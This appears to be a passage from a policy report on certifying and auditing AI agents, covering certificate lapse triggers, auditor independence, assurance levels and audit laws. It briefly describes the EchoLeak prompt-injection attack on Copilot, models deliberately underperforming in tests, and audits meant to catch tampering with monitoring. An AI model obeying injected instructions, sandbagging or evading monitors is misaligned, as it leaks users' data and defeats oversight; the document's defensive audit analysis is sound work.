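Nobody appears to have published data comparing certified agents with uncertified ones. Vendors' and auditors' announcements describe controls and numbers of tests. AIUC urged the FSB to publish a case in which an institution restricted, delayed or rejected a deployment because the evidence was insufficient, but submitted no case study of its own.

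Comparing certified and uncertified agents fairly would be hard. Careful vendors are probably more likely to seek a certificate, so their agents might cause fewer incidents even if the certificate had no effect. Certified agents may also do riskier work, because customers who give an agent access to payments are more likely to demand a certificate. Researchers would have to compare agents with similar tasks and permissions, and count incidents relative to how much work each agent does.

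A study of whether certification reduces losses would need many agents. Suppose that one uncertified agent in 100 causes a serious loss each year and that certification halves this rate. A study would have to follow about 4,700 certified and 4,700 uncertified agents for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The announcements so far name only a handful of certificate holders.

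Smaller studies could still be useful if they counted more frequent events, such as blocked attempts to exceed a permission. AIUC could publish how many agents fail their first test, how many fail a later quarterly test and which controls the vendors then had to repair. If almost no agents failed, buyers would have reason to suspect that the test was too easy. AIUC has proposed that institutions classify incidents and near misses in a common way, including which control limited the loss. With such records, an insurer could compare claims from agents with and without a particular safeguard.

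## When should a certificate lapse or be withdrawn?

An assessor tests an agent over a few days or weeks, but a buyer may rely on the certificate for months afterwards. Meanwhile, the vendor may replace the model, a developer may add a tool, or an administrator may expand a credential's permissions. Hsu and colleagues warn that a deployment can outgrow its limits without anyone at the institution deciding it should. For example, a bank's alert-triage agent might share a database role with a reporting program. If an administrator gives that role write access so the reporting program can save its results, the agent gets write access too.

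The agent's users and setting also change. New analysts may trust the agent more than the analysts whose approvals the auditor examined did. Feng and colleagues point out that moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may create new tasks that the agent and its user can hand to each other.

A reason to end a certificate is hardest to notice when the deployment hasn't changed. Suppose a bank uses an agent to detect money laundering, and launderers learn that banks look for deposits just below the reporting threshold. They start spreading the money over dozens of people's accounts instead. The agent now misses more crimes, even though it has the same model, tools and instructions as on the day of the test.

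A certificate lapses when its period runs out. Before then, a certifier may suspend it until the holder fixes a problem, or withdraw it altogether.

### A time limit and a list of triggers

Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, the alert-triage agent's claim lasts at most one month, and ends sooner if a change matches an invalidation trigger listed in the Profile. The list is machine-readable, so software can compare it with the running configuration every day.

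The list sorts changes into those that void the Profile, those that require partial retesting and those that don't affect the claim. Changes that normally void the Profile include a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, and new ways for agents to delegate to each other. A change to the model or harness also voids the Profile if it can alter the behaviour that testers measured.

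A trigger works only if the change is detected. The time limit covers everything else, including new criminal methods. Hsu and colleagues also suggest revoking a Profile automatically after a set number of days unless somebody reasserts or revalidates it with fresh information. Revalidation would be a much stronger condition than reassertion, because an owner who signs the same statement every month can easily stop checking whether it is still true.

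### Four changes to the alert-triage agent

Hsu and colleagues don't specify which changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited retesting, so a certifier has to use judgment. A certifier could reasonably classify four changes to this agent as follows.

| Change | Effect on the certificate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model with a newer version | Void | The model writes every draft, so the old results on fabricated facts may no longer apply |
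| The bank lets the agent close low-risk cases | Void | The certificate prohibits this action, and analysts would no longer approve those cases |
| The transaction search returns 100 results per page instead of one long list | Partial retest | The agent's permissions are the same, but it might read only the first page |
| The bank puts a new logo on the printed case report | None | Other software adds the logo after the agent has finished |

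For the search tool, testers could rerun the cases with long or incomplete histories and check the drafts for invented facts. A stricter certifier might void the certificate, because the example claim stops applying after any "material change" to the tooling and nobody has defined "material".

Some changes that look cosmetic can affect how the agent or the people using it behave. Rewording one sentence of the agent's instructions can change what it does. Moving the "approve" button to the top of the analysts' screen doesn't change the agent, but analysts may then approve cases without scrolling down to the evidence. The certifier would have to retest the approval step.

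The bank saves time and money whenever it classifies a change as cosmetic, so it shouldn't make that decision alone. The certifier can list which changes count as cosmetic before issuing the certificate, and require the bank's software to report every change, including those the bank considers trivial. The bank also needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before changing the model, since it can't report an update it doesn't know about.

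### When thousands of agents share a platform

According to Hsu and colleagues, the bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one platform. Fully testing every agent would be impractical. If reviewing the test results took 250 hours per agent, 1,000 agents would need 250,000 hours, or about 140 people working for a year.

Hsu and colleagues would instead test the platform's ceilings once and record them in a Platform Baseline Profile. Each agent's Profile refers to the baseline for shared controls. The platform already records how each agent is configured, so software can write most of the agent's Profile. An independent assessor can concentrate on the platform and the riskiest agents.

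However, all of these Profiles can fail together. If a tester finds that one agent can read another department's customer files, the claim that the platform keeps departments' data separate is false. That voids the baseline and the Profile of every agent that relies on it. Using separate Profiles without a baseline would not avoid the problem. For instance, an overly broad credential template would affect every agent built from it, but none of their individual Profiles would show the fault.

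Some faults affect only some of the platform's agents. If the currency converter is wrong, for example, only the agents that use it need retesting. Hsu and colleagues therefore require a platform to keep a precise map of which agents depend on which components. Without it, the bank would have to suspend every agent or guess which ones were affected.

A breach of the platform's limits would still void 1,000 Profiles at once, and managers would have a strong incentive to call the breach immaterial, so an outside certifier should decide whether it is. The bank can reduce the disruption by first blocking payments and outside messages across the platform, then retesting the most consequential agents. If it keeps any of the others running in the meantime, a named person should formally accept the risk.

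### Approving updates in advance

Medical device makers also need to update AI software after a regulator approves it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. *Predetermined Change Control Plans For Devices*, a section of the U.S. Code that Congress enacted in December 2022, lets a manufacturer make a change without a supplemental application if the change is consistent with an approved plan.

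FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely impact. The agency advises including only a "limited number" of changes (FDA Law Blog, *Small Change*, 2025), each described specifically enough for the manufacturer to test it. The plan should also state whether each update is automatic, when it will happen and how many of the devices in use will receive it. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

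A plan for the alert-triage agent's new search tool could specify that the tool will return 100 results per page, that testers will run 300 cases with long histories, and that the bank will restore the old version if the agent misses a page or invents a fact. If the tool passes, the bank could install it without waiting for the certifier. A plan to "install the vendor's next model" would be much weaker, because nobody can yet describe how that model will behave.

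The U.S. Code requires that a device be safe and effective without the planned change, and the same condition would be useful for agents. A vendor whose agent invents facts could not then get a certificate by promising to fix the problem next month.

The other condition applies to devices that reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. The U.S. Code allows a manufacturer to compare the new device only with the version of the older one that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. Certifiers of agents could similarly compare each update with the last version they tested in full. Otherwise, ten updates could each pass as a minor change from the previous version but together produce an agent that nobody has examined.

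### The suspension of Cruise's driverless permits

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to decide whether to stop a system it had already approved, the driverless cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to the DMV's suspension order (California DMV, 2023), a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped, but then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

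Cruise representatives met the DMV the next day. According to the order, the video the DMV saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the rest of the footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect.

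California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal grounds. The first two apply to the deployment permit and the last two to the testing permit.

- The performance of the vehicles showed that they were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information about its technology.
- An act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
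- Cruise was engaging in a practice that required immediate suspension for the safety of people on the road.

The crash involved a car with a deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might respond to a pedestrian in the same unsafe way. It let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver. A certifier could do the same for agents that share a platform, suspending every agent that might have the fault unless a person closely supervises it.

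Cruise could request a hearing, but the request would not delay the suspension. The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* allowed immediate suspension when vehicles were unsafe, or when a manufacturer misrepresented safety information or deployed functions not disclosed in its application. For other faults, such as failing to report a change within ten days, the DMV had to give 30 days' written notice. A scheme for agents could make the same distinction, with immediate suspension for an undisclosed payment tool but prior notice for a late report about a harmless change.

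Even so, Cruise's driverless cars could legally operate for 22 days after the crash. The power to suspend a certificate immediately is of limited use if the certifier depends on the company for evidence. Certificates for agents should therefore give the certifier direct access to the relevant logs and allow suspension if the company withholds them.

California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that, when Cruise cars blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit. It negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet instead. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can limit a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in the vehicle. It can also act against a company that fails to respond to a preliminary request for information. Comparable restrictions on an AI agent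 would be fewer alerts a day, a narrower set of customers or a second approver.

A private certifier has less power than the DMV. The DMV's suspension order barred Cruise from running driverless test cars on public roads, and police could impound any that it ran. If a private certifier withdraws a certificate, the bank may be free to keep using the agent, though contracts and insurance can give the withdrawal some force. Hsu and colleagues suggest a technical way to enforce it, in which the agent's credential refers to its Profile and other systems check the Profile before accepting a request. A payments system could then refuse an agent whose Profile is no longer valid.

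### Retest often or monitor continuously?

Frequent full retests find problems before customers do, but they take a lot of analysts' time. Suppose an update raises the rate of fabricated facts in the agent's drafts from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A retest of 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fabrication, but analysts would spend 250 hours checking the drafts at five minutes each.

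Continuous monitoring is cheaper and uses real cases, but it can be slow to find rare failures. If analysts check 200 random drafts a week, they have an 18% chance of seeing a fabrication in a given week. On average they would wait more than five weeks for the first one, and the certificate would have expired by then. Monitoring works much better for large changes. If the fabrication rate rose to one in 50, the analysts would have a 98% chance of noticing in the first week.

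Full retests also slow security fixes. Suppose the vendor repairs a flaw that lets hidden instructions extract customer data, and a full retest takes two weeks. If installing the repair voids the certificate, the bank must leave the flaw in place to stay certified. Feng and colleagues would allow faster renewal for minor updates, which helps if the repair is small. For a larger repair, the bank could install it the same day, run a short set of tests agreed in advance, and limit the agent to gathering records until the full retest is complete.

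The best arrangement is probably to monitor continuously and use the results to decide when to retest. Software can easily check permissions and versions every day, and a change on the trigger list should start a retest immediately. Analysts can sample the agent's work for gradual deterioration. Full retests at fixed intervals, such as AIUC-1's quarterly ones, would catch some of what the sampling missed. Hsu and colleagues accept that some risk remains between observations.

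### What happens to unfinished work

A bank that knows when its agent's certificate will lapse can retest early and avoid an interruption, but a suspension may come in the middle of a task. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a vendor releases a new model for a bank's payment-exceptions agent. The release matches an entry on the trigger list, so the Profile is suspended until the retest, and the bank's governance committee sees the change in its inventory the same day. The bank then has to decide what to do with the agent's work in progress.

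Switching a system off at once can cause harm. According to the California State Assembly, a rounding error shut down the automated driving system of a Pony.ai test car in 2021, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. An agent that stops between debiting one account and crediting another could leave a customer without their money. Continuing to act in order to stop safely can also cause harm. Cruise's car made its situation worse by pulling over, which is normally a safe response. Testers should therefore interrupt an agent at several points in its work and check what state it leaves behind.

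California's rule for emergency zones is a useful model for suspending an agent. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), driverless vehicles may not enter a closed zone, and those already inside must leave. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet out. A bank could likewise stop giving a suspended agent new cases and have other software or a person complete or reverse any transaction the agent has started.

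The alert-triage agent can't move money, so the bank can revoke its credentials immediately. Analysts take over its open alerts and get a list of the records it has read. They should treat any recommendation still awaiting approval as unchecked. If the bank suspended the agent for inventing facts, they also have to reopen alerts they dismissed on its advice, going back at least to the last test it passed.

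When an agent is suspended, staff have to take over its work. A bank that has replaced most of its analysts may be unable to process 10,000 alerts a month by hand, and its managers will then be reluctant to suspend the agent even when they should. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier should ask the bank to do the work without the agent for a day.

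## Who should audit agents, and what makes an auditor independent?

In the example of the bank's alert-triage agent, an auditor noticed that analysts were approving nearly every recommendation within seconds. The auditor needed the approval log to find this pattern and enough experience to see why it mattered. Reporting it also required having little to lose by upsetting the bank. The bank still didn't act in time to prevent a loss. A useful audit therefore depends on access, expertise, incentives and the power to act on findings, and no type of auditor is strong in all four.

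### Six candidates

| Auditor | Access | Expertise | Incentives | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's internal audit department | Logs, settings and staff, on any day | Knows the bank's work, but may lack people who can test AI | The bank pays its salaries | Can take a finding to the board |
| Accounting or certification firm | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on controls and evidence, but may need AI specialists | Usually earns its fee from the company it audits | Can refuse a certificate or report a failure |
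| Specialist non-profit | Whatever the developer agrees to | Strong on how models behave | Needs the developer's cooperation for future work | Can publish, if the contract permits |
| Government institute | Mostly voluntary cooperation | Strong on models and national security | Doesn't need fees, but follows government priorities | Can advise, but usually can't stop a deployment |
| Sector regulator | Can often demand records by law | Knows the industry, but may lack AI specialists | Answers to the public, but may lean on the industry's knowledge | Can restrict or penalise a firm |
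| Insurer | Whatever it makes a condition of cover | Knows about losses, and can hire testers | Pays claims, but also wants to sell policies | Can raise the price or refuse cover |

An internal auditor is the most likely to notice a gradual change in how analysts behave. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, do not count internal audit as independent, even when the department is separate from the product teams. They propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Several co-authors work at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which would gain from more demand for audits.

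Specialist non-profits know the most about testing models, but they are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. They estimated that the whole field, including government institutes, probably had a few hundred full-time employees. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest groups, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. These groups mostly work under confidential contracts negotiated with each developer, and a developer that dislikes a finding can refuse them access to its next model.

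Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor, such as an accounting firm, take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the parts it can't do itself. For the alert-triage agent, the bank's internal auditors could check the approval log every week, and an outside firm with AI specialists could test the agent before certification. The bank's supervisor should be able to read both sets of findings, because it may be the only party that can stop the agent against the bank's wishes.

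### Who ran the tests?

The three grades of evidence in Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile depend on who tests the agent. At Level 1, nobody tests it, and a named owner signs a Profile that the bank has compiled from its own documents and settings. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor tests the agent in the bank's environment and signs a separate report.

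Hsu and colleagues write the levels of the four axes as

L(P) = (L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

for the autonomy tier, the operational design domain, the action classes and the control envelope. Suppose an outside assessor has tested whether the alert-triage agent stays within its domain and its permitted actions. The bank has examined its own approval log, but nobody has tested the control envelope. The levels are then (2, 3, 3, 1), and because the lowest counts, the headline is Level 1.

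If the bank also pays the assessor to test the controls, the levels become (2, 3, 3, 3) and the headline rises to Level 2. To reach Level 3, the bank must let the assessor examine how analysts approve recommendations, which is probably the part it would most like to keep private. The rule is useful because it gives the bank a reason to spend money on improving its weakest evidence.

At Level 3, the assessor runs the tests instead of the bank, but uses the same testing tool under the same requirements. If the test scenarios contain no incomplete transaction histories, both the bank and the assessor could miss an agent that invents payments to fill the gaps. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and success criteria, rather than check the ones a company has already selected. A certifier could combine the two approaches by requiring the standard tests and reserving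 part of the assessor's time for cases the bank has not seen.

An outside assessor still has to rely on the bank's records, since even a Level 3 claim about the autonomy tier is based on the bank's own approval log.

Hsu and colleagues also propose a separate label for agents that an accredited assessor has tested in a shared environment, with hidden scenarios that change regularly. The label would let a buyer compare agents from different banks. It doesn't raise the headline because it adds no assurance about how an agent behaves in production. Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled who would qualify as an independent assessor, which conflicts of interest would disqualify one, or whether a registry should spot-check Profiles. Until someone settles these points, "independently tested" could describe very different relationships between a bank and its assessor.

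### Four levels for auditing a developer

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits of developers. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Access | Confidence it supports | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, through the same kind of interface that customers use, plus some internal information | The auditor found no glaring problems in that system | Any deliberate concealment, and differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
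| AAL-2, moderate | Months of deeper access to important systems, internal safety documents and interviews with staff | The auditor's own evidence supports the company's claims in the areas it sampled | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and the auditor would notice most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
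| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, records that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditors | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, it could say that the company had not secretly done any large training run, because the auditor could account for the company's computing power.

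Independence requirements get stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor mainly has to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between the auditor and the company, and limits how much of the auditor's income may come from one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They call their cost figures loose estimates.

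### Why a developer's audit does not certify the bank's agent

Suppose an auditor spends six months at a developer and confirms that the developer's main product refuses to help with fraud. The finding doesn't apply to a bank's agent built on the same model, because the auditor has never seen the bank's tools, credentials or analysts.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system after examining only one part. An auditor can make the same mistake about a developer, for example by judging it by its best-behaved product and missing a riskier internal one.

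They conclude that an auditor should examine the whole developer, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. This makes sense for the risks of model theft and dangerous use inside the company, which a test of one product would miss. But it takes the auditor even further from the bank's deployment. The bank would learn a lot about its supplier from a perfect AAL-4 audit, but it would not learn whether its own analysts read what they approve.

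A bank should still want its supplier to undergo an audit, because the bank can't investigate some important questions itself, such as whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests or whether the developer reports changes honestly. An auditor with access to the model's internal workings and the developer's records has a much better chance of answering them.

### When the audited company pays

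Most auditors earn their fees from the companies they audit. This arrangement is convenient because the company knows what it needs and can give the auditor access. However, an auditor that reports too many faults may lose the client.

Credit-rating agencies, to which Zeltser compares AIUC, had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. If an issuer of mortgage securities expected a poor rating from one agency, it could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and the agencies' pursuit of market share, but also flawed computer models, too few resources and weak public oversight. Changing who paid would not have been enough, because an independent agency with a flawed model can still give an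 inaccurate rating.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows a different conflict. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let selected Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. In its 2020 final report, the House of Representatives' transportation committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the FAA's representatives at Boeing who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

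These employees needed to keep their jobs at Boeing, even though they didn't have to win a contract. They also knew things that an outsider might never have learned, including the result of the simulator test. A regulator that replaced them all with outsiders would have removed the conflict of interest but lost much of that knowledge. A better arrangement for agents would let a bank's own testers do much of the testing, give them a protected way to report directly to the regulator, and have outsiders test the most dangerous actions.

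### Which remedies change the incentive?

A simple calculation helps to compare the remedies. Let R be the profit an auditor expects from a client in future, and d the chance of losing the client by reporting a serious fault. If the auditor hides the fault, it pays a penalty L with probability q, the chance that somebody finds out. On money alone, the auditor does better by reporting only if

qL > dR

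Suppose an auditor expects $1 million in future profit from a client and has a 50% chance of losing that client if it reports a fault. Reporting the fault then costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If there is a 5% chance of discovery and the penalty is $2 million, hiding the fault costs only $100,000 on average. Many auditors would report it anyway out of professional duty, but an audit system should not depend on that.

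Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve this, because the client can still replace the auditor next year. Paying auditors from a fund that all companies contribute to would have the same weakness if clients still chose their auditors, since each auditor would have to please a client to get its share of the money.

Assigning auditors works better because it brings d close to zero. Good evidence supports combining it with pooled fees. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and arranged for others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their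 pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A measurement of chimney smoke is also much easier to check than a judgement about an AI agent.

Rotation reduces R, since an auditor that must leave next year has little future profit to protect. However, a new auditor has to learn how the company works, and AAL-3 requires a lead auditor who stays for several years. A fixed term of perhaps four years, which the company could not end early or renew, would give the auditor time to learn and little reason to please the client. This would work only if the company also could not reward the auditor in other ways, such as with consulting contracts.

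Liability raises the penalty, L. In the example, L would have to exceed $10 million before reporting became the better choice. A large accounting firm could pay that, but a non-profit with 20 staff might go bankrupt, so it might refuse difficult audits or write reports too vague to rely on. Raising the chance of discovery is probably more effective. If an oversight body re-examined 30% of audits and always found what the auditor had hidden, the expected penalty would be at least $600,000, even if L stayed at $2 million.

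Accreditation can provide this kind of check if the accrediting body inspects completed audits and doesn't just approve firms once. An auditor that loses its accreditation loses all its clients, which can be a much larger penalty than a fine. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The accrediting body has to be independent too, so it matters that AIUC both accredits auditors and sells insurance for the agents they assess.

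Another common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are few developers. An auditor that worked only for them would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%. Firms that audit deployed agents could meet the limit more easily, since many more companies use agents than build frontier models.

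The shortage of experts creates a similar problem, because many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company, but would let specialists who hold such shares contribute if they disclose them. They don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence comparing the alternatives. For the riskiest agents, assigning auditors from a pool of qualified firms, with regular re-examination, seems the most promising, because it doesn't rely on a penalty large enough to bankrupt the auditor.

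### Insurers with money at stake

In making the case for their company, AIUC's founders argue that insurers have a reason to find faults, and this argument could apply to the whole insurance industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers should test how agents perform, attack them to find weaknesses, and use the results to set prices. An insurer could also require regular tests while the policy is in force. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a market for insuring agents.

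There is a long precedent for involving insurers. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues also cite a project that pooled data from settled medical malpractice claims and used it to advise doctors, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. In both cases insurers learned from losses across a whole industry, which no single hospital or manufacturer could have done.

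Most insurers, however, do not yet audit AI agents. Trout and colleagues say that most of the risk falls under "silent coverage", existing policies that neither include nor exclude AI. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering an agent has no reason to test it. In surveys they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These figures come from different questions put to different people, so the gap is only suggestive.

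Large shared failures weaken the incentive further. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If an insurer covers 1,000 agents and 300 use the same model, a defect in that model could produce 300 claims in a week, far more than the insurer planned for. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, including those caused by failures at model suppliers. Such exclusions protect the insurer but remove its financial reason to look for the defects that could affect the most people.

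An insurer may also prefer to raise its price rather than demand a repair. If an agent causes $50,000 of losses a year and the customer will pay $80,000 for cover, the insurer can make a profit without requiring a repair. Insurers are most useful as auditors for losses that are frequent enough to measure, and a regulator still has to deal with rare disasters.

### What the law requires

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement so far. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York already required developers to publish safety information, but not to undergo such audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

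The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce it, and the bill gave private citizens no right to sue (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The law also covers how much access auditors get and what happens to their results, including publication, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

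A bank that uses somebody else's model falls outside this requirement. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* explains that a "frontier developer" is a person or company that trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. The bank's alert-triage agent could therefore cause serious losses without being subject to an Illinois audit.

The audits will check, among other things, whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. The developer writes this framework, although the law lists subjects it must address, such as catastrophic risks and cybersecurity. A company with modest commitments could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones, so readers of an audit report should look at what the company promised as well as whether it kept its promises.

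In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills to regulate AI auditors, neither of which is limited to large developers. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. An organisation must have enough technical expertise and must not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management. That company may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill itself doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

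An earlier draft of the law gave companies a stronger reason to pay for a voluntary audit. If someone sued a developer over harm from a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. This is probably better for people who suffer harm, because a weak audit gives a careless company less protection, but it also gives companies less reason to get audited voluntarily.

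The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which examines controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. These rules could apply to a bank's agent if the bank commissions such an audit. A test against a private standard such as AIUC-1 would probably not be covered unless it was also used to show compliance with state law.

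AB 1405's independence rules became less specific as the bill developed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to its summary, the final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and from having interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

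The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary and places no duty on a bank that deploys an agent. Its value will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may examine, and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though it isn't yet clear how far either has done so. Embedded evaluators could see much more than METR could in its ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and might notice a change in safety practice before the company releases a model. But if the company chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them, they have the access of a high-level audit without its independence. The companies could make the pledges credible by publishing the evaluators' contracts, including the terms on who may end the contract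 and whether the evaluators may publish criticism without permission.

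## What records does an audit or investigation need?

An auditor with full access to a bank's records will still learn little if the bank kept the wrong ones. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that claims "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check this, the parties have to agree on which version of which policy applies, which emails and dates the claim covers, which records would show whether the claim is true and who writes them, and what counts as a pass.

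An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts on the claim that every email complied with the policy. A single email that broke the policy contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every email and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

An investigator also has to explain why an agent broke a policy, which takes a wider set of records.

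### Causes, and the records that reveal them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that accident investigators in aviation and other industries use to trace human error. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three types.

- System factors are the same in every task. They include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the harness. For example, a coding agent may leave a bug in place because its harness doesn't show it all the error messages.
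- Contextual factors belong to a particular task or setting, such as a vague request or a web page with hidden instructions. A customer service agent may give generic advice because a limit on database requests stopped it from looking up the customer's orders.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, make a poor choice, or carry out a good choice badly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

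Most incidents have more than one type of cause, and each type suggests a different fix. If a web page tricks an agent into leaking data, the developer can filter what the agent reads, and the company using the agent can block the site.

Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of information.

| Information | What it includes | What it mainly helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside material the agent read, written reasoning, outputs, and the inputs and outputs of each part of the harness | All three types of cause |
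| System documentation and access | Exact versions and settings, a history of changes, and a way to run the same system again | System factors, and any cause that investigators can test by repeating the task |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, permissions and errors, and its state before and after the agent used it | Contextual factors |

Under this proposal, every incident report would include the less sensitive items, such as the model version and a description of the tools. The developer and the company that uses the agent would keep the rest for investigators.

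### Why public incident reports leave most of this out

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take their cases from news articles, and journalists rarely see an agent's logs. Companies could share the logs voluntarily, but these may contain customers' data or trade secrets, and someone could use them to sue the company. Trout and colleagues report evidence from cyber insurance that firms suppress the findings of their investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence.

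The public advisories on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, lack records that an investigation needs. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The advisories describe the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as hostile and obeyed anyway. They also could not assess Microsoft's fix, because that would require the logs, the model's written reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

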